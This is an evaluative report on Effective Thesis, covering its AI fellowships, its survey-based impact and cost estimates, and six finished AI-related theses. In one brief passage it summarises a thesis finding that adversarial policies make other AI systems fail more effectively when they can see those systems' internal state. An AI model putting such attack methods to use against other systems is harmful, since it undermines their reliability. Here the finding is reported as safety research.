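Effective Thesis offered six fellowship projects in 2025, three of them on AI. These covered coordination on nuclear and AI risks, the geopolitics of AI governance, and semiconductor regulation. The mentors came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California; the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington; and Uppsala University in Sweden.

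The Uppsala project probably belonged to a working group at the university's Alva Myrdal Centre for nuclear disarmament. When the Alva Myrdal Centre (2025) announced the group that January, its leader, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, was still working out its research areas and looking for funding. The centre's *International AI Governance* now lists three fellows (two doctoral students and a master's student), all of whom also appear on Effective Thesis' fellowship page.

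The group's subjects include what AI governance can learn from nuclear governance, and how to learn from such analogies more systematically. This is close to Zaidi's question, and Dafoe is one of the group's advisers. But a student who joins the group can ask Hatz whether a comparison is sound, which is more helpful than a list of books. The group can also use the student's findings, but the student has less freedom to choose the question.

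#### How students get a project

Effective Thesis says its team vets every project, but its fellowship pages don't explain what the team checks. Vetting could mean that a project is important, that a student can finish it, or only that the mentor is reliable.

According to Effective Thesis' *Fellowship*, each applicant completes a test task, which the team reviews along with the application. Promising applicants have a call with the team, and the mentor then interviews those who do well and makes the final decision. Students may not approach mentors directly. Once the project begins, the student and mentor decide how often to meet, and Effective Thesis checks on progress. Fellows are usually unpaid.

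Applicants who like none of the projects can propose another topic that fits the organisation's aims. According to Effective Thesis' *Key Services*, the best participants in the eight-week Accelerator may become fellows and develop the topic they chose there.

Fellows work eight to ten hours a week for two or three months, roughly 70 to 130 hours in total. A bachelor's or master's thesis takes 300 to 600 hours, so the mentoring may end before the student has done most of the work. Some mentors and students have continued for more than six months, which seems a better length for a thesis.

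The fellowship has also become less tied to theses. The earlier terms were for students using the project as their final-year thesis. By mid-2026, Effective Thesis was also accepting independent projects, recent graduates and people early in their careers. This makes it easier to find someone for a project that a mentor wants done, but a graduate's independent project doesn't make use of work a university already requires.

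Applications for the July 2026 cohort were due by 3 June, and the two-month fellowship was due to start on 15 July. Effective Thesis also planned a cohort for October to December. The fellowship page lists 21 current fellows and their degrees, in subjects from biomedical engineering to philosophy, but not their projects. A diagram on the page names broad areas of research, including "Empirical evaluation of AI alignment techniques" and strategies for AI governance advocacy. These areas are about as general as the research directions on the older pages, and each project's description gives a narrower question.

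## What students did with the lists and the advice

Most of the evidence on how students used Effective Thesis comes from two surveys it ran itself, in 2021 and 2022. Both came before the question database and the fellowships, so they mainly cover coaching and the older web pages.

### The 2021 evaluation

For the first survey, Effective Thesis sent a feedback form to about 104 people whose thesis deadline had passed by June 2021, and 44 replied. About a third of respondents (roughly 15 people) said the main benefit was changing to a new specific topic or a new general direction. More than half of that group put the chance that they would have changed direction anyway at 40% or lower. About 20% of students said the people they had met were the main thing they wouldn't have got elsewhere.

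At least about eight students thought they had probably written a different thesis because of Effective Thesis. That is a small number compared with the roughly 500 people who had applied by then, though most of those people had not finished their theses. The count also depends on students' guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

A second form, sent to about 100 people a year after graduation, got 15 replies. Twelve respondents answered a question about changes to their career path, and four gave Effective Thesis more than half the credit.

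The organisation expected most of its impact to come from a few students, so it paid more attention to a list of its 36 best cases. Half of these mentioned an effect on the thesis topic and 39% mentioned connections. The list has two categories for AI:

| Area | Best cases | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance or policy | 14% (5 people) | 6% |
| AI safety/governance | 3% (1 person) | 9% |
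| Both together | 17% (6 people) | 15% |

Coaching's apparent success with governance students and apparent failure with the others depend on a handful of students, and the differences disappear when the categories are combined. If the best cases had been split between the categories in the same proportions as the applicants, they would have included about two governance students and three others.

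About 26% of all applicants had not heard of effective altruism before they applied, and none of them was on the list. Effective Thesis concluded that it works best for students who already have some interest in the movement. That may be right, but these students are also the most likely to have found the same ideas and people without its help.

### The 2022 evaluation

A year later Effective Thesis surveyed 549 people who had used any of its services, and 97 replied. The 72 who had applied for coaching found it most useful for meeting relevant people and for career advice. Fewer said it had helped them refine a topic or choose a new one, which surprised the organisation.

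The two groups were at different stages, which may explain why this result for topic choice looks worse than the one in 2021. The 2021 form went to people who had reached their deadline, but only 32 of the 72 coaching applicants in 2022 had submitted a thesis. Some of the others may not have chosen a topic yet.

The newer services had mixed results. Of the 25 survey respondents who had used the supervisor database, one found a PhD supervisor and another found a mentor for work outside a thesis. A newsletter of jobs, fellowships and funding did better. About half of the 47 subscribers who replied had used something in it, and one got a job at the Global Priorities Institute.

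The survey left out people who had only read the website. The site had 18,723 new visitors in the year to June 2022, about a quarter of whom stayed for more than a minute. Effective Thesis knew of a few people who had acted on what they read. For example, Karolina Sarek discovered Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. But Effective Thesis did not try to estimate how many others there were.

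The surveys would miss a student who took a question from a web page, wrote a good thesis on it and never contacted Effective Thesis, even though the list had served its purpose. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to judge the lists of questions.

### The cost of a changed career

The 2022 evaluation also includes an estimate of what it cost to influence one student. It counts "high-impact cases", which are students who reported a large benefit from Effective Thesis and whose path looked promising to the team. The calculation goes as follows:

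1. Nine people who had applied in the previous 12 months were high-impact cases.
2. Only about one in five people replied to the survey, even among those who had engaged most with the services, so Effective Thesis multiplied by five. This gives 45.
3. Only a third of the people it had helped had reached their thesis deadline, so it multiplied by three. This gives 135.
4. Of 36 earlier cases, 19 still showed an effect a year or more later. Applying that rate of 53% gives 71 lasting cases.

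Effective Thesis had spent about $160,000 over the year, which works out at roughly $1,200 for each case and $2,250 for each lasting one.

The multiplication by five in step 2 matters most. It is valid only if people who ignored the survey benefited as often as those who answered it. In 2021, however, Effective Thesis guessed that there was "little impact hidden in the non-responding cases", though it added that more follow-up might uncover some. If that guess is right, step 2 should be dropped and the cost is about five times higher.

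There is some weak evidence for the 2021 view. In 2022, besides running the survey, the team checked its records against lists of prize-winners, fellows and funding recipients, and asked around. All nine of that year's cases were people who had completed the survey. If there were another 36 among those who hadn't, the search might have found one or two, although students coached that year had had little time to win anything.

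The multiplication by three is also doubtful. It is meant to account for students who had not yet received the form because they hadn't reached their deadline. But the 2022 survey went to everyone who had used a service that year, and 40 of the 72 coaching applicants who replied had not submitted a thesis. At least some of the students in step 3 had therefore already had a chance to be counted. Some effects appear only later, so the right multiplier is probably between one and three.

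The results under different assumptions are:

| Adjustments | Cases | Cost per case | Lasting cases | Cost per lasting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-response and unfinished theses | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |
| Unfinished theses only | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,000 |
| None | 9 | $17,800 | 5 | $34,000 |

The 53% rate includes a few lasting cases that the team discovered late and had never recorded as short-term cases. Excluding them lowers the rate only slightly, to 15 out of 31, or 48%.

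Effective Thesis called the figure of 135 "perhaps still a bit inflated", because people it had helped were more likely to reply, and left readers to decide how much to subtract. The estimate also excludes everyone who only used the website, so Effective Thesis described the costs as an upper bound, but they can't be an upper bound if the number of cases is too high.

Effective Thesis suggests that a lasting case might mean a couple of extra years of research on an important problem. Two years of a researcher's salary would cost much more than $11,000 per lasting case, so the project could be worthwhile even on the less favourable assumptions. But "lasting" only means that an effect was still visible after a year, and not every case involved a change of research. Getting a grant for work a student had already planned, for example, is a different kind of success from changing field. Of the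 students in the report's 15 new cases, eight mentioned their topic or direction, eight mentioned jobs or other opportunities, and four mentioned funding (some mentioned more than one).

### Six finished theses on AI

Effective Thesis' *Finished Theses* lists 29 theses by students it had coached. Four are labelled "AI safety and policy", and two more are about AI in weapons and nuclear command. None of the six can be traced with confidence to a question on the organisation's lists, although one nearly can be.

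Jia Yuan Loke wrote about autonomous weapons for a bachelor's degree at Cambridge. In *Beyond the Ban*, Loke (2018) thanks Janku "for helping me to find this topic", as well as researchers at two institutes that study catastrophic risks. The topic may have come from Effective Thesis's original list, which was still in use when Loke probably chose it, but Loke credits only Janku with helping to find it.

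The thesis is about why autonomous weapons are hard to control and what could be done. Loke compares them with blinding lasers, landmines, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear weapons on their military value, how much of the technology also has civilian uses, and how hard it is to establish that someone has used them. All three factors make autonomous weapons hard to control. Nuclear weapons are just as valuable to armies, but Loke rates them low on civilian uses and on the difficulty of establishing use. Countries could probably agree only on a treaty with a narrow definition, so Loke argues for adding rules of responsibility for governments, companies and researchers, and for building a taboo like the one against nuclear weapons. Loke later became a research associate at a centre for AI and data governance in Singapore.

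In *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Perry used the United Nations talks on information security, an area of failed or fragile diplomacy, to work out what problems countries would have in cooperating on AI.

Perry studied the fifth round of talks, which had ended in 2017 without an agreement. Perry recommends a committee that would coordinate voluntary standards, since these are easier to change than a treaty and could lead to firmer agreements. Perry says the thesis helped with getting a job in operations and administration at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but doesn't say where the topic came from.

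Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, tested whether people trust an AI adviser too much in a nuclear crisis. The 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea and decided each time whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the warning data looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI adviser put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Of the participants whose adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no adviser and 9.1% of those who had already seen the adviser make a bad mistake.

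The average group had fewer than 40 people, so the gap between the first two figures is only about eight launches. Burga also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so people may defer to any adviser, whether or not it is an AI. Still, AI safety research needs this kind of evidence about people, and a student collected it with a survey.

Burga thanks Effective Thesis for introductions to experts in nuclear security, and credits Professor Herbert Lin, who knew the field, with suggesting a study of human trust in AI. It isn't clear whether Effective Thesis introduced Burga to Lin.

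Lara Lawniczak's thesis, *Normative Universals for Intelligent Machines*, began with the broad question of whether there are universal values that AI could be aligned with. She planned to compare several social theories, found that this was too much for one thesis, and settled on the sociologist Jürgen Habermas, who held that moral norms are valid if everyone affected could agree to them in a fair discussion. She proposed having artificial agents carry out that discussion, but didn't know enough about the technology to test the idea. She thanks Janku and the team for their support and advises other students to start with a very precise question. She went on to study computing.

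Jamie Bernardi's thesis contributed less to AI safety than his later career did. Effective Thesis' *Finished theses*, an older version of the list, lists him as working on the interpretability of neural networks, but he ended up developing a method for training models to mark out regions in medical images. Bernardi (2023), in *Bayesian Priors for Physically Motivated Label Smoothing in Segmentation Problems*, says he knew at the time that it wasn't a particularly important contribution to alignment, and that a better sense of the open problems would have helped him a lot. He later worked on a widely used introductory course on AI safety. The older list also includes two other AI safety theses in progress, one of them on inverse reinforcement learning, but neither appears among the 29 finished ones.

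The sixth thesis, Stephen Casper's *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is the most technical. Casper found that AI systems that learn to make another system fail do this better when they can see that system's internal state. He went from Harvard to a PhD at MIT on related problems. His note on the thesis doesn't mention Effective Thesis.

### Students who came for something else

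One of the high-impact cases from 2022 was a master's student in mathematical logic and computer science who was already interested in AI alignment. The student told Effective Thesis that coaching had encouraged them to pursue it, because they felt there was a supportive community. Their coach also suggested the PIBBSS research fellowship, and they got in. They rated the career advice 10 out of 10 and estimated an 80% chance that they wouldn't have found the same value elsewhere. Their account didn't involve any of the listed questions.

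In another case, a listed question clearly did lead to a thesis, though not one about AI. Koen Schoenmakers found the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda on the website and wrote his undergraduate philosophy thesis on a topic from it. He then moved to biosecurity research at Stanford, which he had also first read about through Effective Thesis, and later accepted a PhD place in moral psychology at Harvard.

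### The research award

In autumn 2022 Effective Thesis held a competition for finished theses, with $1,000 for each winner and $100 for each commendation. Janku reports in *Exceptional Research Award by Effective Thesis (ETERA)* that there were 35 entries, six winners and four commendations. AI alignment was underrepresented among the entries, and Janku doesn't describe a winning thesis on AI. He wondered whether students in the field preferred other prizes, or published their work as blog posts instead of theses.

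The award provides a rough comparison between students who had been coached and students who hadn't. Reviewers gave the coached students higher scores for likely benefit to the world and for progress on the problem, but lower scores for rigour and novelty. This could be because coaching improves the choice of topic and leaves the research itself to the university, or because students who already cared about the same problems as Effective Thesis were more likely to ask for coaching. Each entry also had only one reviewer, so a few strict reviewers could have shifted the averages.

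Twelve entrants answered a question about whether Effective Thesis had influenced their topic, and four said yes. Janku couldn't tell whether the award, the coaching or the website was responsible.

### Since 2022

Effective Thesis planned to repeat its evaluation every 12 months, but it doesn't appear to have published another, and there seems to be no outside assessment. Since then, it has mostly published information about its reach. Effective Thesis' *Shape the Future Through Impactful Research* reports more than 200,000 website visitors since 2022, which makes the lack of information about readers a bigger problem than before.

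Effective Thesis now says it has supported more than 2,000 students, though it doesn't define "supported", and coached more than 500, with over 165 expert advisers. The coaching total may include little recent work, since nearly 800 people had applied by mid-2022 and only about a quarter of the earlier applicants had dropped out before their first call.

Effective Thesis' *Success Stories* features five of the six AI theses above. It describes the subjects of four, gives only a name for Burga, and includes almost nothing about how the organisation helped. Effective Thesis provides even less information about the fellowships and shows no finished project from them, so outsiders cannot yet compare the work of students who had a mentor and a vetted question with that of earlier students who had a call with a coach.
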